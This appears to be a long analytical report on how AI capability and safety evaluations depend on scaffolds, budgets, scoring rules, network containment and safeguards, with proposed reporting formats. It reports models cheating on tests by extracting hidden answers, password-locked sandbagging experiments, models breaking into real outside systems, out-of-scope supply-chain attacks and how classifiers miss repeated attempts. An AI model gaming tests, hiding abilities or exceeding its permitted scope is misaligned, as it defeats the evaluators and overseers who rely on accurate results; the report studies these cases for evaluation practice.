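METR compared the horizons using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results at random and recalculates the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result leans towards Triframe, but neither difference is statistically significant.

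A small token budget could have lowered the commercial scaffolds' scores. Opus had 8 million tokens per attempt, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at that limit. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and in preliminary results the time horizon barely changed.

METR lists other limits that it did not remove. GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model specialised for coding, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 does, although METR's note expresses doubt that it would more than double the horizon. The software connecting the two products to the tests was still rough, and prompts that discourage giving up early might help moderately. Both products are also designed for a person to check in on the work, and GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, although the tests had no user to respond.

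The note makes a large hidden gain from these two products unlikely for these two models on METR's tasks. It does not show that the scaffolds are equivalent, because METR set no margin and its estimates are imprecise. For example, METR's January 2026 update put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The same update gives some evidence that scaffolds matter. When METR moved to new testing software, two of five models scored significantly lower on the same tasks, and the horizon of one of them, o3, fell from 94 to 78 minutes. An attacker's scaffold could also differ from all of these, since its builder would design it for one purpose.

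### Tests in which the ability is known

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so nobody can tell how much of it an evaluator has missed. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability in a model themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

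Fine-tuning, which briefly trains the model further on examples, worked well when the examples were good. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. When a weaker model produced the demonstrations, performance usually stayed well below the true level, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used.

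Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens those that a scorer marks as correct. This recovered most of the coding ability but did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. Training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning may both work poorly for a dangerous skill that exceeds human expertise, because nobody can write good demonstrations and the model may rarely succeed unaided.

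In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test. Another team tried to find them. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the testers judged only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and suspected all three honest ones. When they could also train the models, they judged two correctly.

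These results are more useful for estimating ability than for detecting sandbagging. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which made it a poor detector. These false alarms do little harm to an evaluator arguing that a model lacks an ability, who needs the model's highest score whatever the reason for a lower one. But demonstrations of tasks on which the models were not sandbagging did not restore the hidden ability, and neither did training against refusals.

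A real model may hide an ability in ways that are harder to undo than a password lock. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning cannot estimate what tools and agent scaffolds would add. Even an evaluator who recovers every ability in the model's weights still needs to allow for what a scaffold could add.

### Setting a safety margin

Suppose a developer would consider a model dangerous if it solved half of a set of attack exercises. The best score so far is 24%, with an uncertainty of 5 points. Better scaffolds have added up to 15 points in half a year, so the developer allows the same for the next half-year:

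24 + 5 + 15 = 44, which is below 50

The same numbers give an early-warning threshold of 50 − 5 − 15 = 30%. A model that scores 35% is still below the level of concern, but the developer should already add protections or investigate further.

The allowance of 15 points is the hardest number to justify. Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to put past gains on one scale. They asked how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the technique:

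compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the computation used to train the model, and *C*′ is the amount an unassisted model would need to match the improved score. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5. For agents, they used a result in which GPT-3.5 in a scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a set of programming problems. LATS searches through many possible solutions. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain was more than 10. The scaffold also used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

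This historical estimate comes from other people's experiments and covers one benchmark and models from 2023. It compares an agent with a plain prompt, whereas METR compared two working agents, which leaves less room for improvement. These limits make a factor of 10 unsuitable as an allowance today. Still, a scaffold alone once closed the gap between two generations of models. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer" for this reason, with protective measures that start below the level known to be hazardous.

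Developers have found such buffers hard to put into practice. The first version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold buffer for increases in model scale. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. A later version, since replaced, allowed release if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which left the size of the margin to judgement.

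The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For sabotage by AI systems, this argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy expects further support, such as monitoring, restrictions on the systems and evidence about their tendency to deceive. For automated research, it says that thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with milder measures attached, may also be sensible. Arguments from inability are already becoming harder to make for automated research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting more difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

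### A conclusion with an end date

*Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (November 2025) states the conditions on which its conclusion depends. METR asked whether the model, or OpenAI's further development over the next six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or let an AI system survive independently of human control. It considered the speed-up unlikely and independent survival very unlikely.

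The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR projected this forward using a deliberately high growth estimate and reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It set an upper bound of 20 hours to allow for other projection methods, and still considered that too low for either danger.

| Condition | Basis |
|---|---|
| No sudden break in the trend | METR assumed this and could not rule out a break |
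| No known technique or internal tool that would drastically raise performance and that METR had not seen | OpenAI's assurance |
| No training that would lead the model to hide relevant information | OpenAI's assurance, and no sign of sandbagging in 81 transcripts |
| No other scaffold that would change the conclusion | METR's tests of two alternatives, on a slightly different set of tasks |
| A period of six months | The span of METR's projection |

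METR did not independently verify OpenAI's assurances. In METR's own tests, both alternative scaffolds did worse than its main scaffold, and the time horizon in Codex was below an hour.

METR also left a margin for a better scaffold. A scaffold would have had to multiply the tested model's horizon by more than seven to take it past 20 hours. If OpenAI's newer models had reached the projected 13 hours and 25 minutes, a factor of 1.5 would have been enough. The six months ended in May 2026, so the report no longer supports a claim about what OpenAI develops now. Readers can tell this without knowing what has changed since, because METR stated the period.

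### Scaffolds that nobody has built yet

A critic can object that no margin covers unknown scaffolds. Past gains come from techniques that people have already found, and the next technique may bring a much larger gain. For another benchmark, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from LATS at a factor of about 400, although they had only two data points and called the estimate very uncertain. An allowance of 15 points, or a factor of seven, may be too small.

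The objection is right about a claim without an end date, but a margin that expires at the next test only has to cover the gains that appear before then. At each retest, the evaluator can use the best scaffolds available and increase the margin if the last one was too small. A developer can also retest early when someone publishes a scaffold that does much better on related tasks.

How well this works depends on how quickly large gains arrive compared with the time between tests. Frequent testing can rush elicitation, which is partly why Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six in 2024. But a test every six months gives little protection against a technique that doubles scores within a month, or against a scaffold that its builder keeps secret.

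The developer must also be able to act on a bad result. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, retesting can still reveal that the argument from inability has failed, but the company cannot take back the copies other people hold. The margin would therefore have to cover every scaffold those people might ever build, and no available evidence supports such a margin.

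## Published results that changed when an assumption changed

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments designed to measure the effect of a scaffold or a budget. In 2026, several published results also changed, or their meaning did, because an assumption behind them changed or proved false. The assumptions concerned what the agent remembers, what counts as a success, whether the test network was closed, and whether the product's safeguards were running.

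A few published cases can't show how often an assumption matters, though one clear case is enough to prove that it can. People tend to publish a second result when it differs strikingly from the first, and they rarely write a separate post about a repeat that changes nothing. For example, METR's repeat with four times the token budget, which barely changed the time horizon, was one check within a longer note. To estimate a frequency, researchers have to decide what to run before they know the outcome, as Liu and Han did with their grid of models and scaffolds.

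### What the agent remembers: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who completed the same levels.

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished much longer commercial games. OpenAI's engineers read some of the attempts and blamed two features of the official scaffold (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only the moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

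Suppose the model works out at move 10 that stepping on a blue tile rotates a wall, and plans its next twenty moves around that. At move 11, the history still shows that it stepped on the tile, but the model has lost the plan and must work it out again. It must also work out the rule again unless it wrote the rule in a note. Much later, move 10 drops out of the history, and the model may have to spend more actions rediscovering the rule, which lowers its score.

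OpenAI changed two settings, keeping Sol's reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping old messages. Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. The 25-point gain is the combined effect of both changes.

Two months later, ARC Prize tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in two scaffolds. Its Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model selects. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between calls, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and are for the semi-private set, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to the providers whose models it tests. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it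 acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two scores most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the difference between the scaffolds ranges from 36 to 81 points, so the effect of context handling depends on effort. A likely reason is that a model that thinks longer before each move can rebuild more of what the scaffold discarded. That doesn't explain why Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness. Chance may have contributed, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

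Scores in the Provider Adapter harness are so close to 100% that they can no longer show whether more reasoning helps. Runs there also cost less at every effort setting, at $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000.

ARC Prize wants the same minimal scaffold for all providers, so that differences in scores come from the models. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under these conditions. According to The Decoder, the benchmark's makers said at its release that they also wanted to measure the model's own intelligence and leave out the human ingenuity that goes into a scaffold built for one task. In a trial with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

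OpenAI replies that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and that ChatGPT and Codex both use them. On this view, the official scaffold tested Sol under conditions that OpenAI's users rarely encounter.

The Duke trial is a good argument against scaffolds tailored to particular games, but it has little force against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about any game. ARC Prize's point about comparison is stronger. If each provider uses its own context handling, a gap between two models may come from that handling. The better score therefore depends on the decision. Someone ranking models from different providers needs the Standard score, while a company that will run Astra with retained reasoning on long jobs learns more from the score with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize now reports both, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains what each scaffold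 does.

Labels matter because people compare scores from different harnesses. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness the improvement is 55 points rather than 92, which is still very large.

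Sol's 38.3% comes from the public set, so it can't replace the missing Provider Adapter score. There is also no simple way to convert scores between the two sets. In the official scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the other set, even though ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects lower scores on them.

Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set in a scaffold that discards the model's reasoning after each action and the oldest messages when the history grows long. The original result should have included this description of the scaffold, because a reader who knew it would have had little reason to expect the same weakness in Codex.

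### What counts as a success: three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol but found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests.

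The same attempts gave three very different horizons, depending on how METR scored the ones with cheating:

| Scoring of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

For example, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three properly, fails three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out (three of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Under the first rule, the rate is below the 50% that marks the horizon, so the horizon is shorter than these tasks. Under the third, the rate is well above 50%, so the horizon is longer than these tasks and has to be extrapolated. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much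 its testers couldn't measure it*, METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so a figure of 270 hours is far longer than any task METR tested.

When used to estimate ability, all three rules rely on a guess about what the agent would have done if it had not cheated. Scoring the attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed, and scoring them as successes assumes that it would have solved the task properly. Leaving them out assumes that they would have gone like the other attempts on similar tasks, which is doubtful if the agent cheats mostly when a task is hard. Leaving them out also discards data, and METR had no results left for several of its most informative long tasks. This is why the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work.

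The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, needs no such guess if the question is how often the agent does the job as instructed. A customer who asked for a working program did not get one if the program passes the tests without working. But if the argument is that the model is unable to do something, the same rule can give a dangerously low score, because a model that cheated on a task may also have been able to solve it.

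Cheating that nobody notices counts as success in all three rows. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. A new system prompt could therefore change the 11.3-hour figure without changing what the model can do.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

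METR's post gives all three figures, the scoring rule behind each, and a warning against relying on any of them. Quoting 11.3 hours alone leaves out this context and can mislead. Transformer notes that this figure puts Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but the comparison depends on METR's usual rule. Other evaluators also have to choose how to score cheating. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

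### Whether the test network was closed

Irregular, a security company, tests AI models for their developers. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated company network and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access. In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that this was false in some tests because a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

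Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. OpenAI (2026) reported that in another test the name of an invented target matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Models from Meta were also affected, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

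Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario and says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios.

The evaluators were therefore mistaken about the environment they were using. It is hard to tell how much this changes a capability score. Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, which is too few to visibly move an average if only those scores were wrong. Other scores may also be wrong, because an agent with an open connection can look up a technique or download a tool without harming anyone. This would make the test easier than its description implies, much as web access did in Liu and Han's first runs. To find out how many scores were affected, an evaluator would have to count every run with outside traffic.

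The safety conclusion changes more. A break-in at a real company would normally be strong evidence that a model is unsafe, but this model had instructions to break into a target and a false assurance that everything within reach was simulated. Its actions are evidence of what it does under that belief, and much weaker evidence of what it would do to a target it knew to be real. This reverses the usual worry about models that recognise a test, because here the model's belief that it was in a test led to the harm.

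Some of the runs do contain evidence about how models behave towards real targets. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on each time, twice after reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from this contrast, since the models faced different situations and the comparison was not controlled.

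The false assumption also undermined Anthropic's decision to run the tests without the classifiers and monitoring that its public products use. Anthropic left them out to measure what the model itself can do, and it acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

A report on such a test should state what network access someone verified, and when, next to what the model was told in the prompt. A commentary in SC Media recommends keeping a record of the network policy in force for every run, so that an evaluator who later finds a fault can tell which results it affected.

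Unlike in these cases, the evaluators in a July 2026 AISI test opened the connection on purpose, so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, but they misjudged what the agents would do with it. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Those runs show how an agent behaves when a task seems impossible by legitimate means, rather than how it behaves on the task AISI meant to set. The faulty prompt only partly explains the unsanctioned actions, because some agents with correct instructions also took them.

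A later AISI result shows how to report a failed assumption. In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a router error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer machines. AISI reported the error alongside the result, in a passage quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. It also said that internet access was off and that the models had started without login credentials.

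With that information, a reader can work out which claims still hold. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, so both can take over this network from a position inside it. Whether they could have got in from outside is still unknown, and AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. If it had the same unintended head start, its failures are stronger evidence that its abilities are limited than they would have been in the test as planned.

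### Whether the safeguards were running

OpenAI's public models run behind cyber classifiers, programs meant to detect and block help with cyberattacks. The classifiers are separate from the model's weights, so an evaluator with the developer's permission can switch them off without changing the model.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulation for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI changed the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems.

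These attacks are evidence about the model's own tendencies, because nobody asked for them and Astra carried them out more often than its predecessors did under AISI's conditions. Two of those conditions limit even this conclusion. Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

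For the public product, one more number is needed. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the model would complete an attack without safeguards, and *m* the share of those attacks that the safeguards miss. The rate in the product is then

*a* × *m*

With *a* = 29.2%, safeguards that miss 1 attack in 10 would leave a rate of about 2.9%, and safeguards that miss 1 in 100 would leave 0.3%. AISI measured *a* under its own test conditions and did not design the test to measure *m*.

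The classifier's effect also depends on whether the agent can carry on after a block, because it may then try another route. Suppose it makes five independent tries in a run and the classifier misses each one with a probability of 10%. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the rate in the product rises from 2.9% to 12%. A classifier's miss rate on single requests is therefore a poor guide to its effect on an agent that keeps trying.

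Developers tend to fill this gap by describing what their safeguards are designed to do. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour AISI saw. Anthropic goes further and says its deployed safeguards would have blocked its own incidents, but it reports no test of this. Replaying the recorded runs with the classifiers on would be a simple first check, although a replay can't show what the agent would have tried after being blocked.

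Testing without safeguards weakens a capability claim less than a safety claim. The two Astra models' safeguards were also off when AISI tested them on Zero Energy, but their successes still prove that they have the skill to take over that network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum. The results don't prove that a customer could do this with the public product, or that the attack would work elsewhere. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

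A clean result with the safeguards on, by contrast, could be due to the classifiers alone, in which case the safety disappears when someone finds a way past them. Evaluators therefore need to test with the safeguards on and with them off. They should report each result and the safeguards that were running in the same sentence. For AISI's September test, that sentence might be: "With its cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed out-of-scope attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs."

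Even "the public product" can mean more than one configuration. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI, replying to the December result, said AISI had tested a pre-release version, the released model has stricter protections, and wider access requires an additional security review. If wider access comes with looser safeguards, a customer who passes the review uses a configuration between the one AISI tested and the one ordinary subscribers use, so neither result applies to it directly.

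## What evaluation reports leave out, and formats for stating it

ARC Prize, METR and AISI published the conditions behind their results, so readers could work out which conclusions still held when a condition changed. Most published results omit that information. Two surveys have measured how much is missing, and several groups have proposed formats for reporting more.

### A survey of 102,000 results

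*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) used software to collect about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from leaderboards, the logs of common testing programs and direct contributions.

In this collection, an entry is one model's score on one metric of one benchmark, and 96.5% of entries lack at least one piece of information needed to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues require only the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum output length. For agent benchmarks, they also require the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The maximum length is missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. Every entry for an agent benchmark lacks both the plan and the limits.

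These requirements are modest, since an entry can meet them without any information on safeguards or permissions. But an item also counts as missing if the software failed to collect it. For example, if a developer reports the temperature in a PDF appendix and a leaderboard copies only the score, the temperature counts as missing.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the database that supplied the survey's results. The service that ran the model is unknown for 98% of rows. When each of the 31 formats counts equally, it is unknown for 73%, so large sources that publish little besides scores must be raising the overall figure.

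Documentation of the benchmarks themselves looks just as sparse. Reuel and colleagues check 28 fields for each benchmark, such as its goals, scoring rules and known limitations. A field with several parts gets partial credit for each part that has an entry, and the benchmark's score is the average over all 28 fields. The median score is 10.7%, equivalent to 3 complete fields out of 28.

The 10.7% median depends mostly on how many benchmarks have a "benchmark card", which separate software uses a language model to write from published papers and dataset pages. These cards supply most of the 28 fields, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card have 93% of the fields filled and the rest 11%. If two thirds of all benchmarks had a card, the median could be near 90%, even if nobody published anything new about them. The median is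 therefore a poor measure of how well people document their benchmarks.

Reuel and colleagues also looked at who reports results. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had published a score. What counts as a party is not quite clear. Their formula distinguishes only developers, outside evaluators and collaborations between the two. But about 900 pairs (1.8%) had scores from several parties, while developers and outside evaluators both reported on just 180 (0.4%). Many of the 900 therefore apparently had scores from two outside organisations.

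Errors in matching names can distort this figure. In samples of 200, the software identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. If it treats two names for one benchmark as two benchmarks, a pair with two reports is counted as two pairs with one report each. If it treats two different models or benchmarks as one, it creates false disagreements. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Llama 3.2 has a score of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

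When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are surely due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't depend on the number of tasks. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, two runs would differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time.

The comparison is more direct for the 180 pairs with scores from both sides, where outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied 0.0%. Extraction may explain part of this gap, because developers often publish in announcements and PDFs that software reads poorly. Still, the developers knew the settings and could have published them in machine-readable form.

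### Twenty reports read by hand

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) avoided extraction errors by reading 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 themselves. The reports came from developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from outside evaluators such as METR and AISI. Staufer and colleagues scored each report on nine items, giving 0 points for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 0.86.

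The reports covered limitations best. Eighteen of the 20 mention them, eight comprehensively. Only 12 mention assumptions, and none does so comprehensively. Reporting was weaker still on access, which covers how much computation and time the evaluators had and whether they tested the system with or without its safeguards. Thirteen reports contain nothing on access, and none earned full marks for it. Only some of the 20 describe the scaffold in detail. Readers of the others would have trouble telling whether a result applies to a different agent or to a product with safeguards.

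Reports earn points for disclosure, whatever the quality of the evaluation. If evaluators admit that nobody reviewed their work and explain why, they get full marks for the item on review. The sample is also small, the points depend on the raters' judgement, and the newest report dates from February 2025. METR's list of conditions for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that practice has improved in at least one place since then.

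### What each format records

Staufer and colleagues turned their nine items into a template, the audit card. It covers the evaluators' justifications, assumptions and limitations. It also covers who carried out the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators can add this information to an existing report instead of writing a separate document.

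Every Eval Ever stores each run as a file in a fixed layout, so that software can compare results from many sources. Each file records the source of the result, the model, the settings and the scores, and an optional second file holds the individual outputs. For agents, the format can also record the tools, the isolated environment and a trace of every tool call. Batzner and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with LLaMA 65B, whose published scores on the knowledge test MMLU include both 63.7 and 48.8 because different programs ran the test.

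The word "harness" can mean either an agent's scaffold or the program that sends out the questions and collects the scores. A harness field in an evaluation record may therefore identify only the scoring program and leave the agent's scaffold unknown.

Evaluation Cards combine these run files with the automatically written benchmark cards. A website shows each score next to warnings about missing settings, conflicting scores and results that only the developer has reported.

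Zhang and colleagues' paper on disclosing the harness proposes a Harness Card, which covers only the scaffold and its surroundings. It has seven parts: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability (what the scaffold logs), verification and governance. Evaluators describe how each part works but do not have to publish the code. Zhang and colleagues completed a short card for the full scaffold from their own experiment. Its execution entry lists a Docker test environment, 50 steps and 120 seconds per step, but omits network access, which is on their list of minimum disclosures. The omission matters when the tasks are public software issues, where Liu and Han caught agents downloading the published fix.

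Two other, narrower templates are STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in developers' model reports, and Eval Factsheets, which document individual evaluations. Reuel and colleagues class both as partial reporting frameworks that store no data from runs, and note that evaluators must fill in such templates by hand. They compare document types and do not cover fields for scaffolds, tools, budgets or safeguards.

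The table compares the other four formats by the items that their main descriptions name:

| | Audit Cards | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards | Harness Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Whether the test covers the model or the scaffold | Settings and traces of agent runs | Harness, for agent benchmarks | Seven parts, in detail |
| Tools | Not named | Tool and sandbox settings | Tool settings, when scores conflict | Tool list, descriptions and error format |
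| Budget | Evaluators' computation, time and money | Maximum output length | Maximum output length, and limits for agents | Steps and time limits |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on | Not named | Not named | Permissions and human approval |
| Valid context | Context of use, and when the result becomes obsolete | Not named | Intended uses of the benchmark | Not named |

Only the audit card includes a direct question about whether the model's safeguards were on. It also comes closest to specifying a valid context, because it includes a question about which changes would make the result obsolete. Staufer and colleagues give substantial fine-tuning, changes to system components and a new deployment context as examples. The Harness Card is much better for reproducing an agent's configuration, but reproducing it doesn't show which changes would leave the result valid.

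Evaluation Cards include the intended uses of a benchmark, but these can differ from the context in which a particular result is valid. For example, a benchmark may suit coding agents in general, while one result on it applies only to an agent without web access. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave out judgements about whether a score is good enough for a particular use, because the criteria differ between uses and jurisdictions.

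### Warranted reuse claims

Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, start from the use that someone wants to make of old evidence. Despite its title, their paper is about skills, the stored scripts, procedures and instructions that an agent can use again. A skill that worked last month may still run today although a policy, a permission or another program has changed. Cho and Gupta propose a record called a warranted reuse claim:

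WRC = ⟨*s*, *c*, *φ*, *E*, *A*, *D*⟩

- *s* is the skill, in one fixed version.
- *c* is the target context, where someone wants to use it. This includes the goal, inputs, model, tools, privileges, limits on side effects, versions of other software and policies, possible consequences, and time.
- *φ* is the claim, for example that the skill may run with certain privileges.
- *E* is the evidence, with dates.
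- *A* is the set of assumptions under which the evidence applies.
- *D* is the set of defeaters, facts that would cancel the claim.

The record comes with a rule for carrying evidence over to a new context. Each test result supports the claim only if certain premises are true. A result that supported the claim in the old context also counts in the new one if every premise is still true. If nobody knows whether a premise is true, the result doesn't count as support. A failed test may be a defeater even if it comes from another context, so it needs separate treatment. Otherwise a company could discard a failed test by declaring it inapplicable.

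In an example from Cho and Gupta, a skill that checks invoices has passed 12 tests, three each for privileges, document reading, tax calculation and the audit log. Then the tax software changes how it rounds. If only the tax tests depend on rounding, the company can keep nine results and repeat three. If each test costs *k* and working out the dependencies costs *h*, this saves 9*k* − *h*. If the dependencies are hard to trace, it may be cheaper to repeat all 12.

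The rule can fail when the list of premises is incomplete. In another of Cho and Gupta's examples, someone tests a backup by checking that the file exists and its checksum is correct. A database upgrade leaves both premises true but makes the backup impossible to restore. Under the rule, the old evidence still counts, because nobody listed the ability to restore as a premise. Cho and Gupta acknowledge that their argument depends mainly on the list being complete. They ran no experiments, and they accept that existing methods with the same information about dependencies might do equally well.

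An evaluator would have to change several parts of this record to use it for models. The item under test would be the model together with its scaffold, whereas Cho and Gupta treat the model as part of the context. A provider may change a hosted model, while a script that a company has stored stays the same. The evidence would also have to include rates and their uncertainty, and the context would need entries for the budget and for safeguards such as classifiers.

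The list of premises is the hardest part to adapt. An engineer can read a script to see which programs it calls, but nobody can read a model's weights and list everything in the context that affects its behaviour. Gringras found that a few sentences in a prompt could change a safety score by many points. A cautious evaluator would therefore assume that any change to the model or its prompts breaks a premise of the evidence about behaviour. Evidence about a check in the scaffold's code can still hold after the model changes, as it does with the Airlock.

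### An evaluation record for the coding agent

The record below combines these ideas for the company's coding agent. Every version, date and number in it is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this configuration, fewer than 1% of runs change a file outside the assigned repository |
| Result | 300 runs, none with an outside write (95% upper bound: about 1%) |
| Useful work | 207 of 300 issues repaired |
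| Blocked attempts | 4 outside writes that the model requested and the file tools refused |
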